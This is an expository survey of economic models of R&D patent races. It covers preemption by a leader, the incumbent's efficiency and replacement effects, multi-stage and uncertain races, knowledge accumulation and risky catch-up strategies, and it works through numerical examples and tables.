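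A race can bring society large benefits for each dollar spent and still be too fast. In the earlier winner-take-all race, the discovery is worth $46 million to society, twice the private prize. At the rivals' effort of 0.167, the expected benefits have a present value of $40.1 million and the research costs $7.2 million. Society therefore gets more than $5 for each dollar spent on research, about the same as Jones and Summers's conservative figure for the whole economy.

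Yet the level of effort that is best for society is still only 0.129. At that level, the discovery would come about ten and a half months later on average. The delay would cost $1.5 million in benefits, but the firms would save $1.8 million on research. The average return is high because having the discovery is worth far more than the research costs, but the last dollars spent only bring it forward slightly.

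Estimates of the return on an extra dollar of research spending, such as the 58 percent found by Lucking and colleagues, avoid this mistake and account for the customers that firms take from each other. They are good evidence that American firms as a group do too little research, but weaker evidence about any one contest, because they average over thousands of projects with very different prospects. The economist Lehr compared the value of listed US firms' patents with their research spending between 1975 and 2014 and found large, persistent differences in returns from firm to firm.

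Comparing the estimates with the break-even ratio from the two-firm race also cannot show whether racing firms spend too little. In that race, the rivals' pace was right if the discovery was worth 3.1 times the private prize. Lucking and colleagues found a social return about four times the private return, but their ratio compares returns on one more dollar of spending, while the break-even ratio uses the whole value of a discovery. Economy-wide averages also include government research, which may have a higher return than firms' own. Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, notes that Fieldhouse and Mertens put the social return on non-defence government research at 140 to 210 percent, compared with Jones and Summers's baseline of 67 percent for all research.

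Many of the projects behind these averages may not have been races. Mansfield's group interviewed executives at the innovating firms and their likely competitors, and found that in most cases nobody else had been working on roughly the same innovation. For one of the new products sold to other businesses, a rival's research had also succeeded. Mansfield judged that the rival would have brought out its version on the same date even without the winner, so he credited the winner only with the benefits society received before that date.

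## The case that the firm in front wins without a fight

The earlier calculations of waste came from memoryless races, where no firm can fall behind. When experience counts, a firm that expects to stay behind may do better to leave. In 1983 Fudenberg and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, a head start of any length, even a day, makes the other firm drop out at once. They called this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity.

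### A month's head start

In their simplest model, each firm does research at one fixed intensity, which costs c a year. Its hazard rate, μ, depends only on its experience, meaning the time it has spent on research, and rises with it. A firm that stops cannot come back. The two firms are identical except that one starts earlier. Because the later firm cannot speed up, it can never catch up in experience while the earlier one keeps working, though it can still win by luck.

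A firm's expected profit, if the prize is P and the interest rate is r, is

∫ e^(−rt) · S(t) · [μ(t)P − c] dt

where S(t) is the chance that neither firm has made the discovery by date t. A rival reduces a firm's profit by making S(t) fall faster.

Proposition 1 of the paper applies when a firm working alone would expect a profit, two firms that both stayed to the end would expect losses, and one firm starts before the other. The game then has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the earlier firm does the research and the later firm never begins.

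Suppose that a firm can't make the discovery during its first two years of research, and that discovery then arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year. The prize is 100, research costs 20 a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. After the first two years, a lone firm's project is worth (0.5 × 100 − 20)/(0.05 + 0.5), or 54.5. With an equally experienced rival, the denominator becomes 0.05 + 1 and the project is worth 28.6.

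| | Firm working alone | Each of two firms starting together |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the project after two years | 54.5 | 28.6 |
| The same, discounted to the start | 49.4 | 25.9 |
| Cost of the first two years | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Expected profit at the start | +11.3 | −12.2 |

A firm's prospects improve as years pass without a discovery, because the money it has already spent no longer affects its decision to continue. Two firms with equal experience would both break even by continuing once each had 0.62 years of it.

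If one firm started a month early and both stayed to the end, the leader would expect to lose 11.2 and the follower 13.2. Just under seven months after it starts, the leader would expect to break even from then on even if its rival never quit, so nothing could drive it out after that. The follower reaches its own break-even point only about nine months after the leader starts. At seven months, the follower would expect to lose another 3.8 by carrying on against a rival that will not leave, so it would quit.

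Both firms can work this out in advance. The leader knows that the follower will drop out within seven months, and nobody can make the discovery in that time, so the follower doesn't lower the leader's expected payoff. That payoff is 11.3 from the start, so the leader has no reason to quit. The follower knows that the leader will stay and that it would later have to abandon any research it paid for, so it never starts.

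If both firms had raced to the end, the follower would have had a 48 percent chance of winning. It drops out anyway because the prize is too small to support two laboratories and the follower can't force the leader to close its laboratory.

In the general model discovery may be possible from the first day, so a rival's presence can hurt the leader early on and the proof needs another step. Imagine that there were a last date at which the leader might quit. After that date, the follower would face a permanent rival. If staying were still worthwhile for the follower, it would be even more worthwhile for the leader, which has more experience, and the leader would not have considered quitting. So the follower must leave by that date. But then the leader, about to have the field to itself, would not quit just before it either. No such last date can exist, and the leader never quits. (The published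 proof assumes that the hazard rate rises smoothly, without the jump in the example, but Fudenberg and colleagues note that a longer proof can do without this.)

The paper illustrates the same argument with a diagram that plots the leader's experience on the horizontal axis and the follower's on the vertical axis. One curve marks the positions where the leader would just break even if both firms stayed to the end, and its mirror image does the same for the follower. While both firms work, their experience grows at the same pace, so their joint position moves up a 45-degree line. If the firms started level, this line would pass through the point where the two curves cross. Any head start, however small, shifts the line to the leader's side, where it meets the leader's curve first.

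The middle condition, that one firm would profit and two would lose, limits how often this can happen. In the example, it holds for prizes between about 86 and 128. With a smaller prize, nobody does the research. With a larger one, two level firms could both expect a profit, so a small enough lead would no longer keep the follower out. If the prize were 150, for instance, the leader would need a head start of about six months to do so.

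### When firms can choose their speed

The follower in the example cannot speed up, and that assumption may seem to settle the result. In Harris and Vickers's 1985 model, which leaves out luck, firms choose their speed. In the version in Vickers's thesis, each firm starts at a known distance from a finishing line. The firms take turns, and each chooses how far to move. Longer moves cost more, no firm gets its money back, and the first across the line takes the prize.

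In an example where firms move in whole steps, firm A is seven steps from the finish line and values the prize at 100, while firm B is six steps away and values it at 70. Taking one step in a turn costs 10, two cost 25, three cost 50 and four cost 90. Five cost more than the prize is worth to either firm. If B were alone, it would take one step at a time, spend 60 and make a profit of 10.

With A in the race, B does not move. B could guarantee a win by jumping three steps at once, but the jump and the remaining three steps would cost 80, more than the prize is worth to B. If B moves only one or two steps, A replies with a three-step jump. A is then four steps from the finish and could cover them in one turn for 90. B would still be four or five steps away and could not afford to finish in one turn, so it would give up and lose what it had spent. Because B expects this reply, it stays where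 it is, and A can finish one step at a time, paying 70 and making a profit of 30.

A is the effective leader here even though B is closer to the finish. In Vickers's analysis, a firm's strength depends on its distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how cheaply it makes progress. A large enough advantage in the last three can make up for being further from the finish.

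In some positions, the winner depends on who moves first. If B were five steps away instead of six, B could move first, advance two steps for 25, and then be close enough to answer any challenge. If A moved first, it could make its three-step jump and win. Vickers calls such positions trigger zones. Under fairly mild conditions on the cost of speed, they shrink to nothing as the time between moves gets shorter. In the limit, the firms almost never compete, because one has the stronger position and the other stays out.

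Vickers regarded the absence of uncertainty as the least satisfactory feature of this model. The model still supports the 1983 result under different assumptions, since Fudenberg and colleagues kept luck and fixed the speed, while Harris and Vickers removed luck and let the speed vary. In both models, the leader can guarantee that it remains the favourite. Richard Gilbert, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, compares such a leader to a sailing boat that can hold its place by blocking its rivals' wind. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, adds that newcomers who start far enough behind have no effect on the leader's pace.

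That guarantee is a strong assumption. It fails if research proceeds in stages that a follower might complete first, or if the follower can make progress unseen. The 1983 paper also considers both cases. For the leader to win without a fight, the follower must also be sure that the leader can and will stay in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that when firms differ in efficiency, each is unlikely to know exactly what the race is worth to the others. Rivals may then compete for a while, until the weaker ones learn that they are weaker and leave.

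### How much of the prize a lead saves

If a lead settles the race, most of the waste described earlier disappears. In the worked example, a lone firm makes the discovery after four years on average and spends 71 in present value. Two firms that both stayed to the end would spend 111 between them and finish a year sooner, which would add only 4 to the present value of the prize. The second firm's spending would be worthwhile for society only if the discovery's value to society were at least about ten times the prize.

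Preemption can also delay a discovery that the public badly needs. In the race to the finishing line, A takes seven slow turns because no rival is pressing it. If a lone firm moves more slowly than is best for society, driving out the follower removes the competition that might have sped it up.

The outcome is different if the firms in the worked example start exactly level. One firm may quit at once because it expects the other to stay, but their positions don't determine which one quits. In another equilibrium, both start and each may quit at any moment, with a probability just high enough to make the other indifferent between staying and quitting. Each firm's expected profit is then zero. On average, the firms use up the profit of 11.3 that a lone firm would have earned by competing to be the only one left. There is a 23 percent chance that both are still working after 0.62 years. After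 that, neither has a reason to quit, so they race until one makes the discovery.

A later model in the 1983 paper, in which firms can vary their effort, produces a similar pattern. Level firms begin with a burst of research, one eventually becomes a monopolist, and on average the initial fight uses up the monopoly profit. Even a small lead prevents this fight, so firms have a strong motive to compete for the lead itself. In the example, starting a month ahead of the rival is worth up to 11.3, so firms that see the opportunity coming would pay to start sooner.

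### An incumbent with a monopoly to protect

An incumbent, a firm that already dominates a market, may have an advantage even without a head start in research. In Gilbert and Newbery's 1982 auction model, a newcomer needs a patent to enter the market, and the firm that spends more on research is certain to get it.

Suppose the market is worth 100 to a monopolist, and 40 to each firm if two share it. The entrant (the newcomer) would pay up to 40 for the patent. The incumbent would pay up to 60, the difference between keeping its monopoly and sharing the market. It therefore wins the auction by bidding just over 40 and ends up with almost 60, instead of the 40 it would have if it let the entrant in. The incumbent wins whenever two competing firms would together earn less than a monopolist, which is normally true because competition lowers prices. Economists call the incumbent's extra incentive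 the efficiency effect.

The incumbent may have no use for the new technology and may buy the patent only to keep it from someone else. In that case, the research produces nothing for customers.

An incumbent may even be able to deter a rival's research without doing any of its own. Harris and Vickers studied a version of their finishing-line race in which the incumbent gains nothing by winning and cares only that the entrant should not win. Keep the same costs per turn, and suppose the entrant is eight steps from the line and would gain 100 by winning, while the incumbent is six steps away and would lose 70 if the entrant won. With no rival, the entrant would spend 80 and make a profit of 20. But if it moves three steps or fewer in its first turn, the incumbent will move three steps for 50 and then wait, ready to finish for another 50 if the entrant gets close. Moving four steps would put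 the entrant out of the incumbent's reach, but would raise its total cost of reaching the line to 130. The entrant therefore never starts, and the incumbent has no reason to do research either, so the discovery is not made even though it would have been worth more to the entrant than it cost.

Preemption can also fail because, as Vickers points out, an incumbent must close every route into its market, while an entrant needs only one. If two different patents would each allow entry, the incumbent has to pay 40 for each. That leaves it with 20, so it does better to accept competition and earn 40. In a standard model where two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, Vickers finds that complete preemption is profitable only when there is a single patent to buy. New routes may also keep appearing, and the incumbent would have to close each one.

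Several incumbents are less likely than one to keep an entrant out, because the incumbent that buys the patent pays the whole cost while the others share the benefit. A joint venture can solve this problem. Vickers shows that incumbents gain by forming one unless the patent offers a major reduction in costs.

Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) raises another objection. If firms can sell patents, an entrant that wins should sell its patent to the incumbent rather than compete with it. The market is worth 100 to one owner and only 80 to two rivals together, so the sale gives the firms an extra 20 to share. With an even split, the entrant receives 50 and the incumbent is left with 50. Winning the patent is then worth 50 to either firm, and the one that can do the research more cheaply gets it. Vickers doubted that this would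 matter much in practice, since competition authorities are unlikely to permit a sale that creates a monopoly.

### What success would replace

Two decades before the auction model, Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A monopolist that invents something better gains only the difference between its new profits and its old ones, while an outsider has no old profits to lose. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

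His argument concerns a new process that makes an existing product more cheaply. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units a day at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist earns the most by charging $80, which sells 20 units and brings in a profit of $400 a day. If a new process reduced the cost to $40, the monopolist would charge $70, sell 30 units and earn $900. The process is therefore worth $500 a day to the monopolist. In a competitive industry, the price would already be $60, and firms would be selling 40 units. An outside inventor could license the process to them for $20 a unit and collect $800 a day.

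If the new process cut the cost to $10, its owner would charge $55, which is less than the cost of the old process. Arrow called such an invention drastic, because the old technology no longer limits what the inventor can charge. The outsider would then earn $2,025 a day, while the monopolist would gain $1,625 because it was already earning $400 a day.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in a monopolised industry. Its alternative to inventing was to go on as before. Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent cannot go on as before, because if it does not get the patent, the entrant will. The same figures produce both results, provided that the two firms would compete hard on price:

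| Daily gain from getting the new process | Cost falls from $60 to $40 | Cost falls from $60 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist that no rival threatens | $500 | $1,625 |
| Monopolist that would otherwise lose the process to an entrant | $900 | $2,025 |
| Entrant | $800 | $2,025 |

With the moderate improvement, an entrant would price just below $60, taking all the sales and leaving the incumbent with nothing. The incumbent therefore gains $900 by winning, more than the entrant's $800. With the drastic improvement, the two firms gain the same amount, because whoever wins will be a monopolist and no profit is lost through competition. The efficiency effect therefore disappears.

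Arrow's result for cost-reducing processes applies only imperfectly to new products. A monopolist can sometimes sell the old and new products to different customers and earn more than an entrant could with the new one alone. *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2023) concludes that a secure monopolist can have the stronger incentive to innovate when customers differ in which product they prefer, but not when the new product simply has higher quality. That second conclusion is disputed, since Gilbert cites a 1998 model by Greenstein and Ramey in which the monopolist can gain more even from a product that every customer prefers.

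### When discovery is uncertain

An incumbent that outbids the entrant in an auction is certain to get the patent, but research spending rarely provides that certainty. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1982), a working paper that became a much-discussed article in 1983, replaces the auction with a memoryless race in which the incumbent keeps earning its existing profits until someone succeeds.

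This adds one term to the equation for a two-firm race. If the incumbent earns π a year from its old product, works at a rate u against a challenger's rate v, and would be left with L if the challenger won, the value V of its position satisfies

rV = π + u(P − V) + v(L − V) − c(u)

As before, a firm's effort depends on P − V, the gain from finishing now. The incumbent's old profits raise V but not P, so it has less reason to hurry. If it slows down a little, it is less likely to win but can expect to keep its old profits for longer. When the innovation is drastic, P is the same for both firms, and Reinganum concludes that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins less than half the time.

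Suppose that one of the two laboratories in the earlier race, with the same $23 million prize, belongs to an incumbent that earns $1 million a year from its old product. Without a challenger, the incumbent would work at a rate of only 0.025 and take about 40 years on average, while a newcomer without a rival would work at 0.11 and take nine. This gap is Arrow's replacement effect with no competition to offset it. When the two compete and the new product will make the old one worthless, the incumbent raises its rate to 0.138, and the challenger works at 0.162. The threat of losing its existing income restores most, but not all, of the incumbent's incentive.

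The outcome changes if the incumbent could still sell its old product after the challenger succeeded. The table keeps the other figures the same and varies what each firm would earn if they had to share the market.

| If the challenger wins | Incumbent's effort | Challenger's effort | Incumbent's chance of winning | Winner in an auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old product becomes worthless | 0.138 | 0.162 | 46% | Either firm |
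| Each firm gets 40% of the monopoly value | 0.072 | 0.071 | 50% | Incumbent |
| Each firm gets 10% of the monopoly value | 0.059 | 0.021 | 74% | Incumbent |

The middle row has the same proportions as the auction in which the incumbent would pay 60 and the entrant 40. The incumbent was certain to win that auction, but here its chance is no better than even. It clearly takes the lead only when competition would destroy most of the market's profits. Gilbert, reviewing the dispute, likewise reports that he can easily construct examples in which an incumbent invests more than twice as much as its challenger, if the old technology is a close enough substitute for the new.

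When the two firms have the same research costs, which one works harder depends on two differences. The first is how much more winning is worth to the incumbent than to the challenger, which is positive if a winning challenger would have to share the market. The second is how much more the incumbent's position is worth while the race is undecided, largely because its old profits are still coming in. The incumbent works harder if the first difference is larger than the second. If the innovation is drastic, the first difference is zero and the challenger works harder, which is Reinganum's result. If the innovation is minor and competition would be fierce, the first difference is large and the incumbent is the likely winner, as Gilbert and Newbery predicted.

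Reinganum attributed her disagreement with Gilbert and Newbery to uncertainty. Vickers thought this overstated the role of uncertainty. Gilbert and Newbery's auction has the same outcome as a game in which the incumbent commits its spending first, while in Reinganum's model both firms choose at the same time. Gilbert and Newbery answered her in 1984 with an example in which the firms choose simultaneously, there is no uncertainty, and the challenger is still more likely to win. An incumbent can therefore be sure of keeping an entrant out only if it can commit enough spending to secure the discovery and if entry would destroy some of the market's profit. Uncertainty in research is one reason the first condition may not hold.

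Patent law can also favor the leader. Parra (2019), in *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, considers patents that protect against later improvements as well as copies. An improver that infringes must pay the current leader a fee equal to the profits its improvement displaces, so part of the replacement effect falls on the challenger. With strong enough protection, challengers invest less than the leader throughout the life of the patent, even if the innovation is drastic. The leader then stays in front because the law makes overtaking it expensive, whether or not it has a lead in research.

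Without that protection, an incumbent usually loses its monopoly to the next drastic innovation in Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, which extends her model to a series of innovations, each better than the last. This happens because the winner of one race becomes the incumbent in the next and invests less than any of its challengers. In *Dynamic Investment Strategies and Leadership in Product Innovation*, Dawid, Keoula and colleagues (2017) find a similar tendency when knowledge does accumulate. The firm with the larger share of the established market is less likely to be the first to bring out the new product.

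## The case that a firm behind can catch up

In the previous section, a month's head start kept a rival out because the leader was sure to remain the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a tiny lead may not end the race if the follower might overtake, either by finishing an intermediate stage first or by making progress unseen. A large enough lead still ends the race in these cases.

### A lucky break in an early stage

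The earlier example had a prize of 100, research costs of 20 a year and an interest rate of 5 percent. Each firm spent exactly two years with no chance of success and then made the discovery at a rate of 0.5 a year. We can replace the two-year wait with a stage that produces its own result, such as a working design, which also arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year. The stage still takes two years on average, but a firm may finish it in two months or in five years.

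If both firms have a design, each expects 28.6, as before, and a firm with a design and no rival expects 54.5. If only one has a design, the firm behind must decide whether to carry on. Its chance of reaching a position worth 28.6 is 0.5 a year, so a year's research brings it about 14.3 and costs 20. It quits. The first firm to finish a design therefore gets 54.5, and the other gets nothing. Two firms that race for the design each expect

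(0.5 × 54.5 − 20) / (0.05 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 6.9

Both therefore start, although each would lose 1.6 on average if both had to continue until one of them won the patent.

A firm that is behind can now compete. If a less experienced firm finishes designs at a rate of 0.4 a year and its rival at 0.5, the less experienced firm still expects to gain 1.9 from the race, because it finishes first 44 percent of the time and its rival then quits. At a rate below about 0.37, it would do better to stay out.

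In the main version of the 1983 paper's model, a firm's rate of completing the first stage rises with experience, so a firm that starts later is behind. Depending on the model's parameters, the follower never starts, works for a limited time, or stays unless the leader finishes the first stage early. The time limit exists because finishing the first stage is worth more to the follower if it happens soon. After enough experience, the leader is so close to finishing the first stage that it would carry on even if the follower finished that stage first. The follower can then no longer drive the leader out, and it may quit even though neither firm has succeeded.

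Dividing the research into stages does not guarantee competition. Fudenberg and colleagues add that a small early lead may again decide the race if firms can raise their first-stage effort until they have used up the profit from winning that stage.

The model also assumes that everyone learns of a first-stage success immediately. In the example, the winner of that stage wants its rival to know, since its position would be worth 42.2 instead of 54.5 if the rival continued without knowing. A real firm may still prefer secrecy, because announcing a result can teach rivals something useful. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models firms that can delay announcing an intermediate success or conceal it.

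### Catching up unseen

In the other model in the 1983 paper, the research itself involves no luck. A firm makes the discovery when it has completed a fixed number of steps. In each period, it can do nothing, take one step or take two. Suppose one step costs 4, two steps in the same period cost 10 and the prize is 110. A firm with no rival would always take the cheaper single steps.

Each firm knows what its rival did in earlier periods but has to choose its pace before it sees the rival's current choice, a delay called the information lag. If both firms reach the end in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles an exact tie.

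Suppose the firms are level with one step to go. A firm that took one step would lose to a rival that took two, so both go fast. Each pays 10 for an even chance of winning 110, so its expected profit is 45.

Now suppose the leader needs one step and the follower needs two. The leader can guarantee victory by going fast, which leaves it with 100. But if it always went fast, the follower would quit, and the leader could have saved 6 by going slowly. If it always went slowly, the follower would pay 10 to go fast, draw level at the finish and have an even chance of the prize, worth 55. Each firm therefore has to keep its choice of speed unpredictable.

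In equilibrium, the leader goes slowly with probability 10/55, or 18 percent. At that probability, the follower's attempt to catch up is worth exactly what it costs, since 10/55 × 55 = 10. The follower quits with probability 49/55, or 89 percent, which makes the leader equally well off at either pace:

49/55 × (110 − 4) + 6/55 × (55 − 4) = 100

The leader expects 100, and the follower expects nothing.

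A firm two steps behind always quits. It could close the gap to one step by going fast against a slow leader, but being one step behind is worth nothing, so it would not recover what it spent.

| Steps left, leader and follower | Leader expects | Follower expects | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 45 | 45 | Both go fast |
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 0 | Leader usually goes fast; follower usually quits |
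| 1 and 3 | 106 | 0 | Leader goes slowly; follower quits |

Hidden progress rarely changes the winner in this example. The follower tries to catch up 11 percent of the time, and it succeeds only if the leader is going slowly. It therefore draws level about 2 percent of the time and wins half of those ties. Further from the finish, it tries even less often. The possibility of being overtaken changes the leader's behavior much more than it changes who wins, and the leader goes fast 82 percent of the time at the last step to protect its position.

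Most of the waste occurs when firms are level. With ten steps to go, each expects to make only 5, while a firm with no rival would make 70. A larger prize makes level firms race for longer. If the prize were 150, they would go fast starting fourteen steps from the end, and much of the extra research would be duplicate work.

If the lag is halved, a firm can take half a step at a cost of 2 or a whole step at a cost of 5 in each shorter period. Its possible speeds and costs have not changed, but it sees its rival's progress sooner. A follower one whole step behind is now two half-steps behind, so it quits. It has a reason to compete only when it is half a step behind. Halving the lag again reduces that gap to a quarter of a step. As the lag approaches zero, any lead makes the follower drop out, which is called ε-preemption.

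A follower stays in contention only if it trails by no more than the leader normally advances during one information lag, the time it takes firms to learn about each other's work. If that lag is six months, the follower might contest a six-month lead but not a one-year lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a similar lag in a model of AI developers. In this model, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond if new capabilities take longer to become visible.

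The follower's expected profit of exactly zero is a special feature of this model. Fudenberg and colleagues do not insist on it, because a follower could expect a profit if research were uncertain enough and the lag long enough. At the extreme, firms that never see each other's progress are like those in Lee and Wilde's model, which can both expect to profit.

### When firms adjust their effort to their positions

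A follower that does not quit may still slow down. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) studied a race with two equally difficult stages. Each firm chooses its effort and can change it whenever either firm finishes a stage, which its rival learns immediately.

The earlier race for $23 million shows how this works if each firm must complete two stages instead of one, with the interest rate still 5 percent and the running cost still u²/2.

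| Position | Effort | Value of each firm's project |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has finished a stage | 0.078 each | $2.9 million each |
| One firm has finished a stage | Leader 0.124, follower 0.055 | Leader $10.7 million, follower $0.9 million |
| Both firms have finished a stage | 0.167 each | $6.4 million each |

As in the single-stage race, a firm's effort depends on how much it would gain from its next success. The leader would gain $12.4 million, because its next success wins the prize, while the follower would gain $5.5 million from drawing level. The leader therefore works more than twice as hard and wins about 85 percent of the time. If the follower draws level, both firms speed up, because each can now win the prize with one more success and stands to lose more if its rival finishes first.

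Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that effort is greatest when the firms are level in the final stage. They cannot prove that a firm speeds up when it takes the lead. Being closer to the prize gives it a reason to work harder, which they call the pure progress effect, but facing a weaker rival gives it a reason to relax. In their simulations, the leader usually speeds up and the follower slows down or quits. They never found a follower that worked harder after falling behind, though they constructed a special case in which one does.

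Whether the follower quits depends on the fixed cost of keeping a laboratory open. In the example, a fixed cost of more than about $170,000 a year would make a firm drop out as soon as it fell behind, even though the prize is $23 million. In general, a follower leaves when drawing level is worth less than the lowest average cost of completing a stage.

Rasmusen's *A Theory of Rivalry* (1989) suggests another reason for a follower to hold back. Catching up brings the follower into the most expensive part of the contest, where spending uses up some of its gain, while a leader that stays ahead avoids that expense. This intuition doesn't depend on the leader being closer to a finishing line. Rasmusen abandoned the draft, and one of its proofs has an acknowledged flaw.

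A leader may also profit from helping its rival catch up. In the example, the two firms' projects are worth $12.8 million together if both firms are in the final stage, and $11.6 million if only the leader is. The leader would lose $4.3 million by sharing its first-stage result and the follower would gain $5.5 million, so both would benefit from a licence at any price in between. Grossman and Shapiro find that such deals are attractive when interest rates are high or when speed is expensive, because two laboratories can then finish the work more efficiently than one. The drawback for the firms is that a licence leaves them level in the final stage, where they compete hardest.

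### Races with more stages

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) reached similar conclusions with more stages. Vickers had worked out both models in his thesis two years earlier, with no interest rate and the same running cost of u²/2.

One of the models is a tug-of-war, in which a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. If the firms are level and one completes a stage, it keeps working at the same pace while its rival halves its effort. If the leader gets two stages ahead, it halves its own effort, but the follower's falls to an eighth of what it was when they were level. Both firms now spend less, but the leader does much more of the remaining research. If a firm needs a three-stage lead to win, it wins 81 percent of the time from one stage ahead and 96 percent of the time from two.

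Vickers admits that few real contests have that form. In his other model, the winner is the first to complete a fixed number of stages. The table gives his results for a three-stage race with a prize of 1. It also gives the leader's chance of winning and what that chance would be if both firms worked equally hard.

| Stages left, leader and follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning | Chance at equal effort |
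|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 80% | 75% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 94% | 88% |
| 2 and 2 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 | 77% | 69% |
| 3 and 3 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 50% | 50% |

Most of the leader's advantage comes from having less left to do. The follower's discouragement adds five to nine percentage points to that advantage. A leader's effort can also depend more on how close the rival is than on how close the leader is to finishing. When the follower has three stages left, a leader works harder with two stages to go than with one, because the follower is then only one stage behind and more of a threat.

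The published paper proves that in the tug-of-war the leader works harder and effort rises as the gap narrows. For the race to a finishing line, it proves this only under certain conditions. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version with continuous progress and firms that may differ in strength, finds that being behind similarly discourages the follower in the cases it solves exactly. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) found that laboratory subjects mostly behaved differently from these predictions.

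### When knowledge does part of the work

In all these multi-stage models, a follower that succeeds once still has to beat the leader in the next stage. Doraszelski removed the stages in his 2003 model, so that either firm can make the discovery at any moment. A firm with effort u and knowledge z has the hazard rate

h = λu + γz^ψ

Here λ measures how much current research helps, γ measures how much accumulated knowledge helps, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge becomes more or less productive as it builds up. The stock of knowledge, z, changes at the rate u − δz, where u is current research and δ is the share of its knowledge that the firm forgets each year, for instance because researchers leave.

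A firm with a large stock of knowledge has a good chance of success even if it does little new research, so it can save money by easing off. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. With the running cost of u²/2, the firm's best effort is

u = λ(P − V) + V_z

where V_z is the value of one more unit of knowledge. P − V is again the gain from finishing now. It is larger for the follower, because both firms would win the same prize but the follower's unfinished project is worth less. If γ is positive and ψ is 1, so that each unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the hazard rate, the follower always works harder than the leader and the gap in knowledge closes.

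Forgetting also helps the follower. Suppose the leader has 0.3 units of knowledge, the follower has 0.1, and both forget 20 percent a year. The leader has to work at a rate of 0.06 to maintain its knowledge, while the follower needs only 0.02. If both work at a rate of 0.05, the leader's knowledge shrinks and the follower's grows.

The result is less clear when knowledge has increasing returns. If ψ is 2 and γ is 1, going from 0.1 to 0.2 units of knowledge raises the knowledge term by 0.03, while going from 0.4 to 0.5 raises it by 0.09. The leader then gains more from further research, which can outweigh its reason to ease off. In Doraszelski's main example of this kind, the follower may work less at first but works harder once the two firms together have about 60 percent of the knowledge they would eventually accumulate.

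The model has no exact solution, so Doraszelski solved it by computer for 1,458 combinations of assumptions, half with constant returns to knowledge (ψ = 1) and half with increasing returns (ψ = 2). He set aside a few that could not be solved accurately. With constant returns, the follower worked harder than the leader in every case. With increasing returns, it did so at every position in only 13 percent of cases, although the gap narrowed at every position in 68 percent. The gap can narrow even when the leader works harder, because the leader also forgets more.

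If the follower works harder than the leader, the firms' total spending can be greatest when they are far apart. Doraszelski finds that, with constant returns and a given total amount of knowledge, two firms spend most when one has much more knowledge than the other. In 74 percent of cases with increasing returns, they spend most when their knowledge is equal, as in the multi-stage models.

A follower that catches up in knowledge may still lose the race. In one simulation with constant returns, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that each firm would eventually settle at, and the follower starts with none. The follower works harder throughout but wins only 28 percent of the time. The leader can ease off because doing so barely reduces its chance of winning.

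When a rival learns more, a firm that knows little tends to cut its effort, while one that already knows a lot tends to work harder, since the race will probably end soon and it won't have to pay for the extra effort for long. This is true whether the firm is ahead or behind. A firm is also more likely to respond by working harder when the prize is more valuable.

### Riskier research

A firm that is behind can also change the kind of research it does. In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), each firm chooses between safe research, which moves it forward at a steady pace, and a gamble that may move it forward quickly or set it back. Only the firm in front can make the discovery, so a follower has to overtake before it can win. Liu finds that a follower always gambles before it quits, no matter how poor the gamble's average result is.

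This example uses the same prize of 100, running cost of 20 a year and interest rate of 5 percent, and the leader makes the discovery at a rate of 0.5 a year. Without the gamble, the follower would quit as soon as it fell behind. With the gamble, the result of a year's gambling has a standard deviation equal to one year of normal progress. The follower then stays until it is almost twelve months behind if the gamble yields normal progress on average, and until it is about ten and a half months behind if the gamble yields only half that on average.

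The leader plays safe in both cases. If the gamble were up to about 29 percent better on average than safe research in this example, the leader would also gamble when the follower was close to quitting, because a lucky result could end the contest. If the gamble's advantage were larger, both firms would always take it.

Anderson and Cabral (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, studied players who cannot quit and who can change how variable their progress is but not its average. Patient players take risks when they are well behind and play safe when they are well ahead.

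Taking more risk may help a follower overtake the leader, even if it doesn't improve the follower's prospects on average. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, Cabral (2000) assumes that firms choose which research path to take rather than how much to spend. Suppose that one path works 60 percent of the time, another works 40 percent of the time, and the leader takes the better one. If the follower takes it too, both succeed or both fail, and the gap stays the same. If the follower takes the worse path, it gains on the leader 16 percent of the time but falls further behind 36 percent of the time. Cabral shows that the follower has an incentive to take a different path even if it is less promising, and that the leader's advantage therefore tends to grow.

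### Which assumption changes the result

What a follower does in these models depends on how it could still win.

| Main assumption | What the follower does |
|---|---|
| The leader can always stay ahead in experience | Quits at once if the prize cannot support two firms |
| The follower may finish an intermediate stage first | Competes if it is not too far behind |
| The leader sees the follower's progress only after a lag | Sometimes competes if its deficit is no larger than one lag's normal progress |
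| Both firms can adjust their effort in each stage | Works less than the leader, and quits if the fixed cost is high enough |
| Knowledge directly raises the chance of discovery | Works harder than the leader, at least eventually |
| The follower can choose riskier research | Gambles until the gap becomes too large |

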